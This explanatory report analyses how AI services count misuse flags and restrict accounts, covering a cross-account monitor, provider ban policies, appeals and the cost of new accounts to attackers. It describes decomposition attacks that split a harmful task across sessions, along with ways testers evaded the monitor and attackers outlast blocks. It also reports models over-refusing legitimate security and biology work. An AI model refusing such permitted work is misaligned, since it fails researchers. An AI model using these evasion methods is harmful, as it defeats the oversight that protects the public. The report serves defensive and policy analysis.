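In a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets by dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that combines such evidence while requests are still arriving.

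The attack used to test a monitor with memory had a weaker open model direct several copies of GPT-5.2, giving each copy only a narrow task that resembled ordinary engineering. The weaker model could solve none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% with this help. A monitor that checked each session separately caught almost every attack whose tasks were all sent in one session, but only about 20% of those spread over several sessions.

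Their defence begins with the same kind of separate check, which gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An encoder then places the request in the nearest cluster of similar requests from all accounts, or opens a new cluster if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests. If the *k* highest scores in a cluster satisfy

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ ≥ θ,

and each is high enough by itself, a language model reads the evidence from the different accounts and decides whether to refuse the new request. A single highly suspicious request can also trigger this review. The sum works like a weighted flag count, except that the service keeps it for a cluster of requests instead of an account.

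Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks with harmless coding and web-browsing sessions. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The separate check caught 75% of attacks, with refusals in a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the separate check 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

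When catching 85% of attacks in the larger background of harmless traffic, the new monitor disturbed 4.3% of harmless conversations and the separate check disturbed 9%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Its advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew, and real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. As with TwinGate, an attack counts as caught when the monitor refuses at least one of the attack's harmful requests.

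Comparing a new request with cluster averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The rest had to wait for the language model's review, but a delay is easier to justify than a refusal based on the same evidence.

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities in 2,985 sessions. They could inspect its scores and clusters. They found that superficial changes could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters and delay the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by checking several related clusters at once and removing duplicates from the evidence.

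The testers also tried ordinary jailbreaks, and the monitor caught these more often as evidence from other sessions built up. Attackers kept reusing variants of an approach even after they switched to a new identity. Switching identities therefore does not always hide repeated attempts, because their content can still connect them. More history within one conversation did not have the same effect, as the monitor's flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

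The experiments simulated attacks on security exercises, and the harmless sessions contained mostly ordinary software work. They did not measure how often the monitor would mistake several honest security engineers for a single attacker. The earlier proof about pooled answers also applies to clustering, which uses only the service's own records.

### What a monitor adds to a flag count

The monitors differ in which requests they can connect, and therefore in whom a service could reasonably restrict.

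| Monitor | What the service must link | Attacks caught | Errors on harmless use | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer of 30 requests | A user's requests over time | 90% | 81–87% of flags were false | Judge reads up to 30 requests |
| Conversation monitor | Requests in one conversation | 94% | Up to 10% of conversations | Judge reads a growing history |
| TwinGate | Nothing | 76% | Under 0.2% of requests | Memory for past traffic |
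| Monitor across accounts | Nothing beyond single sessions | 66% | 1.5% of conversations | Occasional review by a judge |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors, but they allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a service counted each monitor's flags. For the typical user with 280 requests a week, TwinGate's error rate gives an average of at most 0.56 false flags a week, compared with 1.4 for the classifier in the earlier example. The chance of five or more false flags in a week falls from 1.4% to about 0.03%. For the monitor that works across accounts, that chance is about 0.02% at 35 conversations a week. Both estimates assume that the test traffic resembles the user's and that errors are independent.

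Catching a single decomposition attack may still not bring an account to its limit. TwinGate counts an attack as caught if it blocks one fragment, which adds only one flag toward a threshold of five. A service could give that flag more weight than one for a suspicious word, since it rests on a connection between several requests. However, those requests may come from different accounts, and a user who happens to send the third question in a series begun by other people has done nothing to deserve three points. The extra weight is therefore easier to defend when the matching requests come from the same account.

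A monitor can also change the response. HoneyTrap, a defence from January 2026, delays and misdirects suspected attackers instead of blocking them. This could suit a service without reliable identities, because an attacker who is never refused may not know which fragment to reword. HoneyTrap carries the same risk for honest users as Dai and Dong's defence against copying.

A service could instead use the count to decide when to run an expensive judge. Suppose it reviews an account at its third flag in a week and restricts the account only if the judge finds a pattern of misuse. About 16.7% of typical users reach three flags. If the judge wrongly found misuse in one in ten of them, 1.7% of typical users would lose access, close to the 1.4% under a plain limit of five flags. Attackers avoiding review would need ten weeks to raise 20 flags, instead of five weeks under the plain limit.

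The biologist in the earlier example would face a review almost every week. At the same error rate, each review would carry a 10% risk of lockout, which is better than being locked out every week, but over a year of independent reviews the biologist would still lose access about five times. The judge would probably also repeat its mistakes about the same work unless the service recorded why it had cleared the account before.

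## How deployed services restrict accounts after repeated flags

The calculations so far used invented thresholds, and the experiments tested monitors on simulated users. Commercial providers restrict real accounts after repeated flags and publish some of their rules. OpenAI gives the most detail, mainly for developers who build its models into their own products.

### OpenAI's steps, from a delay to a block

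In the November 2026 version of its safety guide for developers, OpenAI describes separate measures against organisations and individual users. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 receives the error and warning email mentioned earlier, and usually has seven days to stop before it loses access.

OpenAI can act faster against an individual user. It can delay an answer for further checks or block the user's safety identifier. A delay gives OpenAI time to withhold the answer, but a block can't take back answers the user already has.

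Most attacks take much less than seven days. The attacker in the earlier example, who needed sixty answers, would send about 500 queries, which takes 25 minutes at 20 requests a minute. The seven-day deadline for organisations would not stop such an attack by itself, so OpenAI would have to stop it with errors, delays or a block on the identifier.

OpenAI listed the same steps in June 2026. By November, developers could also have OpenAI send warnings and deactivation notices about a particular identifier to their own support staff.

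People who use OpenAI's products directly also receive warnings. OpenAI's July 2026 help page, *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, describes a warning as a notice, not a suspension. Reasons for a warning include generating harmful content and trying to get round safety filters. Continued violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation, but OpenAI does not specify how many violations it takes.

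Advice on another OpenAI help page may lead honest users to trigger more flags. When an extra check stops an answer about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI advises people with a permitted purpose to try again with a narrower request. OpenAI also says that an extra check alone does not mean it has found a violation. If OpenAI still counts these retries as flags, users who follow its advice move closer to a restriction. In the earlier example, rewording each misunderstood request five times raised the weekly chance of a lockout from 1.4% to 24%.

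### Permanent and temporary blocks

OpenAI applies its identifier blocks to suspicious biological and chemical activity. It has a separate rule for models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity on its scale of dangerous capabilities. The table compares the general rule with the one in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
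|---|---|---|
| Reason for restricting a user | A violation of which OpenAI is highly confident | Suspicious activity above set thresholds |
| Earlier steps | Possible delays and warnings | Human review and warnings |
| Restriction | Block on the identifier | Temporary loss of access to the models concerned |
| Way back | OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier | Apparently after seven days, or sooner through support |

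OpenAI says it is still calibrating the cybersecurity safeguards, which may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. A temporary restriction limits the harm from such mistakes. With the earlier threshold of five flags in seven days, a typical user would lose about five days of access a year if each lockout lasted a week. If every lockout were permanent, about half of typical users would lose their accounts within a year. Raising the threshold to eight flags would reduce that share to about 0.6%, so a permanent block needs much stronger evidence than a temporary one.

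But a patient attacker can wait out a temporary block. Suppose OpenAI used the threshold of five flags and restored access after a week. An attacker who raised five flags at once, waited seven days and repeated this would reach twenty flags on day 21. Staying below the threshold, at four flags a week, the attacker would reach twenty only on day 28, so triggering the block would be faster than avoiding it. A human reviewer could prevent this by reading the requests and closing the account. OpenAI mentions human review only for restrictions on individual users, and does not promise it to organisations that send no identifiers.

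### Counting flags without keeping the requests

Some organisations have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their requests and answers. For these customers, OpenAI checks individual requests in addition to applying the cybersecurity thresholds. A suspicious request can return an error, sometimes after part of the answer has already arrived. OpenAI presumably acts at once because a human reviewer cannot read the request later.

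The thresholds still apply to these customers, since counting flags doesn't require stored text. But OpenAI would need the text to check whether a customer's appeal is justified, or to run the monitor described earlier, which rereads a user's 30 most suspicious requests.

Google stores prompts, their context and the answers from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in April 2026. For a user who sends 40 requests a day, that gives reviewers a history of 2,200 requests, enough to connect fragments sent days or weeks apart. On its service for businesses, Google did not log the prompts of customers with certain invoiced accounts as of September 2025, and other customers could ask for an exemption, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*.

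### Who the flags count against

Suppose the shop's bot from the earlier example uses an OpenAI model. If the shop sends a safety identifier with every request, OpenAI can restrict a single customer. Otherwise, under the cybersecurity rule, OpenAI may suspend the whole shop's access.

Combining everyone's flags also makes an attacker harder to find. If the shop has 1,000 customers who each raise an average of 1.4 false flags a week, together they raise about 1,400. A threshold of five would cut off the shop after roughly 36 minutes. A threshold of 1,490 would produce a false alarm in just under 1% of weeks, assuming that flags are independent. An attacker who added 20 flags in a week would raise the chance of an alarm only to about 3%, because the weekly total normally varies by more than 20.

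A safety identifier is a code that the developer chooses, usually by scrambling an email address or internal user ID. If a blocked user opens a new account with the developer, the developer will probably send a new code, and OpenAI may have no way to connect it with the old one. OpenAI therefore asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. It also warns that repeated violations can lead to the whole organisation losing access, which gives developers a reason to comply. In its safety advice, OpenAI recommends that developers generally require users to register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

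The shop could also give a new code to an innocent customer whose old code OpenAI cannot unblock. But OpenAI would have trouble telling that customer from a banned one returning under a new identity.

Identifiers link a person's requests only if developers use them consistently. A developer who uses several OpenAI APIs has to send the same identifier to each one, because OpenAI does not carry it over. Two companies will often give the same person different identifiers, so an attacker who switches products may start with a flag count of zero.

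Other providers accept similar codes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes a service that relays developers' requests to several model providers. Vercel forwards a user's identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta so that the provider can act against that user instead of all the developer's traffic. If the first provider is unavailable and the request goes to another, the identifier goes with it. However, each provider keeps its own count, and Vercel does not describe providers sharing flags with each other.

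### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic counts API violations more broadly than OpenAI does when OpenAI has an identifier. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* links API customers' warnings to thresholds of violations across their entire account. For a large developer, such a threshold has the same problem as the shop's combined count. Vercel's documentation suggests that Anthropic can also act against a single user, but doesn't explain how this relates to the warnings.

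Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, and the user can log in to appeal. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing. That member can request a review. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that replies to appeals were taking longer than usual because of a recent launch.

A service can also slow down a suspected attacker without closing the account. Anthropic reserves the right to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party copy of a policy clause from April 2026. Throttling is the closest that Anthropic's published rules come to a rate limit based on misuse, but the clause does not specify how slow access would become or how many violations would trigger it.

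Google describes a similar range of responses for its Gemini API. It may email the customer, temporarily limit usage, temporarily suspend access or, as a last resort for serious violations, close the account. Staff may review a project that is consistently suspicious. Google's notices of suspension or closure include a link for appeals.

According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page from July 2026, Google notifies users of its own AI products when it confirms a violation, and it may restrict their Google accounts after repeated violations. The violations it looks for include attempts to get round safety protections. The risk of losing an email account may deter an attacker who uses a personal account more than one who creates an account for the attack. A wrongly flagged user could lose years of messages and files, so it is especially important to confirm violations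 and allow appeals.

Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes a filter that checks each request separately. If a prompt or answer exceeds a severity threshold, the service blocks the request and returns an error naming the category that triggered the filter. Customers can change the settings. Naming the category helps an honest developer find the problem, but also gives an attacker more information than a plain refusal would. A service can count the flags from such a filter, but the filter itself does not become stricter when someone keeps trying.

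### The Bing Chat cap of 2023

Microsoft introduced a much simpler limit in February 2023, after early users of Bing Chat published long conversations in which the chatbot behaved erratically. On its Bing blog, Microsoft announced a cap of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. It said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Within a week, it raised the caps to six and 60.

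According to *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, Herald Business' summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI discovered that ChatGPT could lose track of its guidelines during extended conversations, which allowed users to persuade it to break them. A cap on turns can interrupt such escalation. The Crescendo attacks described earlier used up to ten turns per conversation and the X-Teaming attacks up to seven, so neither could have run at full length under Microsoft's first cap.

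The Bing Chat cap counted every turn regardless of topic, so someone planning a holiday reached it as quickly as someone seeking forbidden help. Both could continue by opening a new conversation. An attacker could split a task into twelve requests and send them all well within the daily allowance.

### Figures on bans and appeals

Anthropic's published totals give some idea of how often it restricts accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 overturned bans over six months.

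About 3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in each half of 2025. In the second half, the company received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The success rate rose to 10.6% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to correct them, or received more appeals from people with a good case. The figures alone don't show which explanation is more likely.

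They also do not give the rate of false lockouts. The 42,000 successful appeals equal about 0.4% of the bans in the same six months, but some may concern earlier bans. Many wrongly banned people may never appeal, and Anthropic may wrongly reject some appeals. The totals also include bans for reasons unrelated to restricted topics, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. Anthropic does not publish how many honest users a topic-specific limit covered or how many of them it restricted, and both numbers are needed to calculate how often such a limit locks out honest users.

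OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their thresholds in these rules. OpenAI acts when an organisation "repeatedly" reaches high risk levels, and Google may review projects that are "consistently" suspicious. Thresholds between 3 and 24 flags a week in the earlier calculation would all fit these words, but a threshold of 3 locked out one in six typical users every week, while a threshold of 24 locked out almost none. OpenAI also reserves the right to change its criteria as usage changes or it releases new models, so even an accurate estimate could soon be out of date.

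Providers have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below. This reason applies less strongly to total numbers of false lockouts or interrupted attacks. Anthropic already publishes figures on appeals without revealing what triggers a ban. But even a provider would find it hard to count prevented attacks, because a banned user may have had no serious plan, or may have continued with a new account or another model.

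### Suspensions over poisons and biological weapons

News reports from July 2026 show that OpenAI does suspend accounts, but that suspensions can come late. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), a Gizmodo article, summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported on 25 July that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

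The suspensions may have happened up to a year before they were reported. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as continuing since then. Both summarize the *Journal*'s reporting, which relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies, so they don't independently confirm each other where they agree on other details.

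According to The Decoder, some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Suspending those users' accounts could stop further questions but could not take back the answers. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Answering more borderline requests could make account restrictions less effective, because an attacker may finish before raising enough flags to lose access.

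Providers largely decide for themselves when to restrict an account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* notes that US law does not generally require AI companies to report such queries, and that they decide when to suspend a user, investigate further or contact the authorities. OpenAI told the newspaper that it alerts police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm.

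These reports do not show whether the number of flags led to the suspensions. OpenAI could have banned each user after a fixed number of flagged questions, or staff could have found the conversations during a later review. A lower threshold might have prevented the harmful answers if they came only after several flags, but if they came in reply to a user's first questions, only a refusal or a check before the answer could have helped. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to publish the order of flags, answers and restrictions on the suspended accounts, which it could do without revealing the conversations.

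## What the limits cost legitimate users

Providers do not publish how many honest users lose access, so the evidence comes from users' complaints and from tests of how often models refuse legitimate work. Most of this evidence concerns single blocked requests, but a service that counts flags could add each mistaken block to the user's total.

### Complaints about blocked work

In August 2026, a biomedical researcher with a deadline was relying on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for help with a research task through the night when it stopped and displayed a warning about biological research. The same warning appeared when the researcher asked for whatever part of the answer Codex could show. In the researcher's forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reported being unable to get an answer about how the acidity inside infected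 cells changes as a virus multiplies, and another user reported being unable to get a finished manuscript proofread. On the same forum, csernab reports in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that Codex blocked requests to debug code, search for papers and summarise results.

An interruption can do more harm when an agent is working unattended. A chat user can reword the question immediately, but the agent may sit idle until its user returns. If it retried automatically and each retry counted as a flag, it could reach a five-flag account limit before the user noticed.

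Developers more often complain that they cannot tell what went wrong. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a developer whose app has thousands of public users reports getting one warning for the whole account and expects to need more than 14 days to find and fix the cause. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a developer objects that OpenAI bans organisations for obscure reasons and then does not reply. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user who lost an organisation's account suspects that OpenAI mistook routine commands for moving a server for an attack. These posts are examples of what can go wrong and do not measure how often it happens.

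### How often models refuse legitimate work

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 single requests, all legitimate, from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if answers too vague to act on are counted as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It was highest, at 43.8%, for requests about making systems harder to attack.

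Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. They also wrote 46 tasks that concealed a hazard in an attached file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

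Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had processed the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined only 4%. A service that counted the filter's blocks as flags would therefore have recorded more flags against the honest biologists than against users concealing a hazard.

If every refusal counted as a flag, a user would reach the fifth after an average of five divided by the refusal rate.

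| Legitimate work | Share refused | Average number of requests or tasks up to the fifth refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Student defenders, all requests | 12.2% | 41 |
| Student defenders, making systems harder to attack | 43.8% | 11 |
| Routine biology, least restrictive combination | 7% | 71 |
| Routine biology, most restrictive combination | 74% | 7 |

A student defender who sent 40 requests a day would reach the limit in about a day. The figures for biology probably overstate the problem for most biologists, because the researchers chose routine tasks for their alarming vocabulary. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. It also concludes that a model can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more biology requests in general.

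*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing requests that differ only in their target. Each of its 47 protein-design tasks comes in three versions, which target a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The 19 models tested refused between 0.6% and 94.9% of the same 141 requests. Grok 4.20 distinguished the versions best, with a refusal rate 79 percentage points higher for the riskiest version than for the harmless one, although six models refused more often overall. In Claude Opus 4.7 this gap was 65% smaller than in earlier versions of the model, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. More flags of that kind would lock out more legitimate users without exposing more attackers.

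*RefusalBench* and *BioSecBench-Refusal* come from companies that may have a commercial interest in models that refuse less. None of these studies applied a cumulative limit, so they measure the mistakes that could count towards one, not how many people would lose access.

### Allowing more login attempts

Research on passwords comes closer to measuring the effect of a limit. In *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, Brostoff and Sasse (2003) studied ten weeks of logs from 386 users whose login attempts were not restricted in the usual way, so the logs included attempts that a limit of three would have prevented. Only 10% of attempts failed. They predicted that allowing ten attempts instead of three could reduce requests for password reminders by up to 44%.

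This is a prediction from one group of users, not a trial of the new limit, and it concerns demand for help rather than break-ins. Break-ins are harder to study because a failed login can come from a forgetful owner or an intruder. *You have three tries before lockout* therefore proposes simulating users and attackers together to compare limits.

Allowing ten attempts instead of three would weaken a chat service's security more than a login system's. The chance of guessing a random four-digit code would rise from 0.03% to 0.1%. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 14% to 40%. A chat service therefore has more reason to limit retries strictly, even though its honest users may need them as much as people logging in do.

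### Who loses access most easily

Specialists are more likely to hit a limit than their average refusal rate suggests, because refusals cluster around particular kinds of work. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten requests closest in meaning to each request. Models had refused 32.7% of those near a refused request, compared with 12.3% of those near an answered one. A security tester who spends a day on one piece of malware may therefore be flagged several times because of a single misunderstanding.

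Explaining a request may not prevent a refusal. Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission or were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the requests that included these statements to remove them, refusals fell to 13.7%. Models may refuse these requests more often because attackers often make the same claims, so models have learned to associate them with attacks. A student who adds an explanation after a refusal may be flagged again.

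OpenAI advises users whose biology requests are blocked to leave out procedural details they don't need. This can help someone who wants a summary, but a laboratory scientist may need the procedure. The researcher whose Codex job stopped had complained a year earlier that OpenAI was blocking legitimate laboratory protocols because they contained steps someone could act on.

People who share an organisation's account can also lose access because of someone else's requests, however careful they are themselves. This can happen under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, for example, if the organisation doesn't send a separate identifier for each user.

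### Explanations, appeals and milder limits

A service could at least tell users that retries count toward the limit, so honest users know when to stop. Attackers would learn this too, although most probably suspect it already. Disclosing the exact threshold as well would help attackers more than this general warning does, and would be less useful to everyone else.

Anthropic has become more open about some of its restrictions. It told Fortune (2026) that it would make visible a safeguard meant to keep its Fable 5 model from helping to develop advanced AI models, and it apologised for not doing so earlier. A spokesperson said users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic has also published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Security staff can use the list to predict which work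 the classifiers may block, but attackers can also use it to learn where to expect less resistance.

Appeals reveal less to attackers but require staff. If one in ten of the roughly 14,000 users wrongly restricted each week in the earlier example appealed, and each review took ten minutes, the service would need about six full-time reviewers. OpenAI lets users contest warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, usually through a link in the notification email, but does not guarantee to restore closed accounts. The user whose organisation lost its account reported that the message contained no such link. Appeals against temporary restrictions also need quick reviews, because a reply that arrives after the restriction ends can only clear the user's record.

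Delays harm users less than blocks do, but they add up. One diabetes researcher complained that GPT-6 Astra paused for extra checks on every turn of a conversation, and planned to return to Claude. If each pause lasted 30 seconds, a user with 40 requests a day would lose 20 minutes. The pauses could have come from the account-level checks that OpenAI described in June, or equally from a classifier that reacts to each message about diabetes research.

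A service could also count flags separately for each project, so that a security firm that reached the limit while testing one customer's systems could continue its other work. But anyone who can create projects freely gets a new allowance with each one. An attacker with five projects, each allowed four flags a week, could raise 20 flags a week. To prevent this, the service would have to approve projects or cap their number. OpenAI already requires some advance set-up for GPT-6 Cyber, including a list of the network addresses from which a customer will use it.

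### Trusted access and the people it excludes

The evidence on stated permission suggests that a service should verify permission outside the conversation. Trusted access does this by vetting users in advance. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications from organisations, not individuals. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit the institution's mission.

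The organisation must also confirm that it has controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI for certain legal claims if someone breaches the terms using its access. OpenAI can end access without a refund. For a separate life-sciences programme, OpenAI also asks for enterprise-grade security.

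Strict conditions make sense because a vetted account with looser limits is valuable to an attacker, but a pharmaceutical company can meet them more easily than a small laboratory can. The virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. Several other researchers on the forum pay for their own accounts. csernab believed the programme was open only in the US or hard for individuals to enter.

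A doctoral student in immunology suggested vetting individuals every year instead, using a background check, proof of work in biology, a search for publications and a questionnaire. This would admit many people the current rules exclude. It would still favour people with publications, and the student conceded that background checks would be easier for US citizens.

OpenAI accepts individuals for trusted access in cybersecurity, but admission can be unpredictable. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and still being turned down. OpenAI's support staff said they could not explain or override the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The researcher suspected a software fault, since a colleague on the same team got in after a few tries and Anthropic's equivalent programme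 had accepted the researcher at once. Support later moved the case to a private ticket. One case cannot show how often vetting fails, but a threshold that is safe for vetted specialists does not help specialists who are wrongly rejected.

### The privacy cost of linking questions

Restricted topics overlap with private ones. People ask about poisons because a child has swallowed something, and about infections because they are ill. A simple counter doesn't need to keep the text of requests, but the monitor that stores up to 30 requests per account keeps the most suspicious ones, which may well be those the user least wants anyone else to read.

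OpenAI says that automated systems analyse users' content and behaviour, and that it assesses the accounts and conversations these systems flag. The scrambled identifiers it recommends keep a user's email address out of the request, but they don't make the user anonymous. The same identifier appears with every question from that user, and anyone who knows the address and the scrambling method can usually reproduce it.

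Correcting a false lockout can require still more information about the user. A reviewer handling an appeal may have to read the conversations, and trusted access may involve identity documents. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user describes giving a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company, in August 2025. Persona confirmed the user's identity, but OpenAI still refused access to its advanced models and gave no reason. Deleting records sooner would reduce the privacy risk, but it would make slow attacks harder to detect and mistaken flags harder to correct.

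### The case for accepting some false lockouts

Anthropic has openly defended safeguards that often block legitimate requests. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The block allowed it to release the model for other work. *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that users posted screenshots of refusals on school-level biology in July 2026. A message from the product described the safeguards as "intentionally broad".

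A simple comparison of costs shows when such a policy makes sense. Let *q* be the share of locked-out users who are attackers, *e* the chance that a lockout prevents an attacker's harm, *H* the size of that harm and *c* the cost of locking out an honest user. The lockouts do more good than harm if

*q* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

In the earlier example, the limit restricted about 159 honest users for every attacker. If locking out an attacker always prevented the harm, *H* would have to exceed 159 times *c*. If it prevented the harm only one time in a thousand, *H* would have to exceed 159,000 times *c*. The harm from an epidemic that killed thousands of people could easily be that large, but the harm from leaking a shop's discount rule would not.

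*e* is the hardest number to estimate because attackers can turn to other models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) compared answers to a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the openly available models answered, and the expert who wrote the question gave the best of them 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This single legitimate question does not show that open models would help equally with a weapon, but it does show how easily a blocked user can switch. If attackers can switch as easily, a lockout delays honest biologists, some of whom work on vaccines, and prevents little harm.

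A provider can also reduce *c*. Fable 5, for example, passes blocked biology requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets some help and can continue with other work. Locking the whole account harms the user much more, and the extra protection justifies that harm only if the attacker still needs more answers.

Better evidence about the user raises *q*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which summarises a *New York Times* report from September 2026, describes several accounts that Anthropic closed without knowing whether the research was malicious. One scientist asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which can be legitimate work. Anthropic acted because the researchers had also disguised their location and the purpose of their requests. Concealment is stronger evidence of malice than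 an interest in viruses, but it is not proof, because an honest virologist in a country where Claude is unavailable also has a reason to hide their location.

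## What new accounts cost attackers

An attacker who loses an account can get another one, so a per-account limit raises the cost of an attack by roughly the price of the replacement accounts. That price can be high or close to zero.

### A model of attack cost

Suppose an attack raises *F* flags in total, each account can raise *k* flags before the service closes it, and a new account costs *c*. If the queries cost *Q*, the whole attack costs

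*C* = *Q* + (*F*/*k*) × *c*.

If a service permanently blocks an account at its fifth flag, an attacker can raise four flags on each account before moving to the next. An automated search that raises 100,000 flags would need 25,000 accounts, which cost $7,500 at an assumed price of $0.30 each. The search described earlier for a way past a deployed classifier took about 660,000 queries, so it would raise 100,000 flags if the service flagged about 15% of them. Those queries cost $330, so the accounts would make up almost all of the total cost.

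An attack that raises 20 flags needs five accounts, which together cost $1.50. That price won't deter anyone who seriously wants a forbidden answer, but the same limit might make a student give up the large search.

The model also gives the account price at which an attacker would stop. Someone willing to spend $1,000 on accounts can buy 25,000 of them only if each costs 4 cents or less. To stop the same person from carrying out the attack with 20 flags, accounts would have to cost more than $200 each.

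A service can raise an attacker's costs by making accounts more expensive or by allowing fewer flags on each. Cutting the allowance from four flags to two doubles the number of accounts an attacker needs, but it also locks out far more honest users. Doubling the price of an account raises the attacker's costs just as much, and honest users pay that price only once.

### What a phone check costs

Many online services ask new users for a code sent to their phone, to tie each account to a real phone number, but there is now a market for these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) presents an index that tracks their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index averages prices across sellers and gives more weight to those with more verifications in stock.

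The assumed $0.30 is close to the market price. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that throwaway numbers typically cost less than 30 US cents, while a typical verification costs around 50 cents according to COTSI. Prices vary much more between countries than between these two estimates. The table applies the model to the average prices in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which cover the year to July 2025. It excludes the cost of queries.

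| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | Five accounts | 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.40 | $2,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2,500 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1.30 | $6,500 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $16.20 | $81,000 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $24.65 | $123,250 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo identification. But an attacker can use a number from any country that the service accepts, and so can pay the lowest price among those countries. A service could allow fewer flags for accounts with numbers from low-price countries, but this would also restrict honest people who live there.

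These prices can understate the cost because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, even failed ones, a working account from the first seller would cost about $1.24, and 25,000 would cost about $31,000. Much of the difference in success rates came from virtual phone numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block.

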